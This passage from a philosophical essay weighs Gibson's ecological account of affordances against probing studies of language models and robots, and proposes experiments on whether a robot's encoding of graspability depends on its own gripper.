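A follower of Gibson would object to this starting point. On Gibson's view, an affordance is always relative to an animal, so "a cup can be lifted" doesn't state an affordance because it leaves the animal out.

Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly. As a person walks towards a ledge, the light reaching her eyes changes in ways that depend on how high the ledge is relative to her own height. She can pick up this information and sit down without first forming an inner description such as "ledge, 45 centimetres, suitable for sitting". Finding a description inside a language model doesn't count against this view, because Gibson never denied that people can put affordances into words.

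In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He argues that language can produce only concepts about grounding, not grounding itself. He thinks theories of representation make this worse because they deal with contents that we judge as accurate or inaccurate, and we make these judgments in language, so the theories leave out an organism's contact with the world before language. His narrower point is that a method which looks only for states with describable contents may miss a skill that has none. One can answer the broader objection by noting that a theory of digestion doesn't have to digest anything, but this doesn't address the narrower point.

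Both sides accept that errors can occur. Gibson discussed people who mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it. He explained the mistake by what the light did or didn't specify, whereas Harding would look for an incorrect internal state.

### Knowing about affordances

Researchers who probe language models can reply that they study what a system knows about affordances, and that this doesn't depend on how animals perceive them. People know that elephants can be ridden without having seen anyone do it. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe bananas are yellow, and we can study that knowledge without a theory of colour vision. A statement about an affordance can also be true without naming an animal. "A cup can be lifted" is a generalisation about ordinary adults in ordinary conditions, and it allows exceptions, just as "dogs have four legs" is true although a few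 dogs have three.

This reply is sound but incomplete. If the encoding is the same whoever does the lifting, then the researchers have found knowledge of what people usually do with cups. That knowledge is useful to a game-playing program, but "affordance" is a misleading name for it. An affordance is a relation between an object and an agent, so a system has to encode both to represent it, and the probe's reading for "can lift the cup" should also depend on who is lifting. None of the probing studies of language models tested this. The word "affordance" would be justified if the models passed such a test.

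It also leaves out the ability to recognise affordances on sight. Someone who can recite that knee-high surfaces are good for sitting, but can't tell which surfaces in a room are knee-high, lacks most of what interested Gibson. Kennington makes the same kind of point about "red", which children learn from red things rather than from a definition. This omission doesn't harm a study of what text contains, but it does limit studies that present their results as evidence about how models grasp the physical world.

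More sensory data would not automatically close the gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. The model would link "cup" to the movements of countless hands. They argue that this alone wouldn't make its states refer to cups, because the model only predicts recordings, just as a language model only predicts text. On Gibson's view, there is a different problem, which is that the cups in the recordings afforded lifting to the people who wore the device but afford nothing to the model.

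A system that acts is a harder case for both sides. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots, such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on a combination of images, language, the robot's joint positions and its actions. Training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose movements that succeed. Each robot also has a particular body, so a mug that one gripper can hold may be too wide for another.

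Researchers could fit the trained system with a narrower gripper, let it adapt, and check whether its encoding of the mug changes from "graspable" to "not graspable" while its encoding of the mug's width stays the same. They could then edit the graspability encoding and see whether the robot stops reaching. A positive result would meet Harding's criteria for information and use. If the robot failed a grasp and a corrected encoding would have prevented the failure, that would meet the third criterion. Gibson's followers could still say that the robot is attuned to the mug and doesn't describe it. But Harding's criteria don't require a description in words, so the two sides would have to find another observation on which they disagree.
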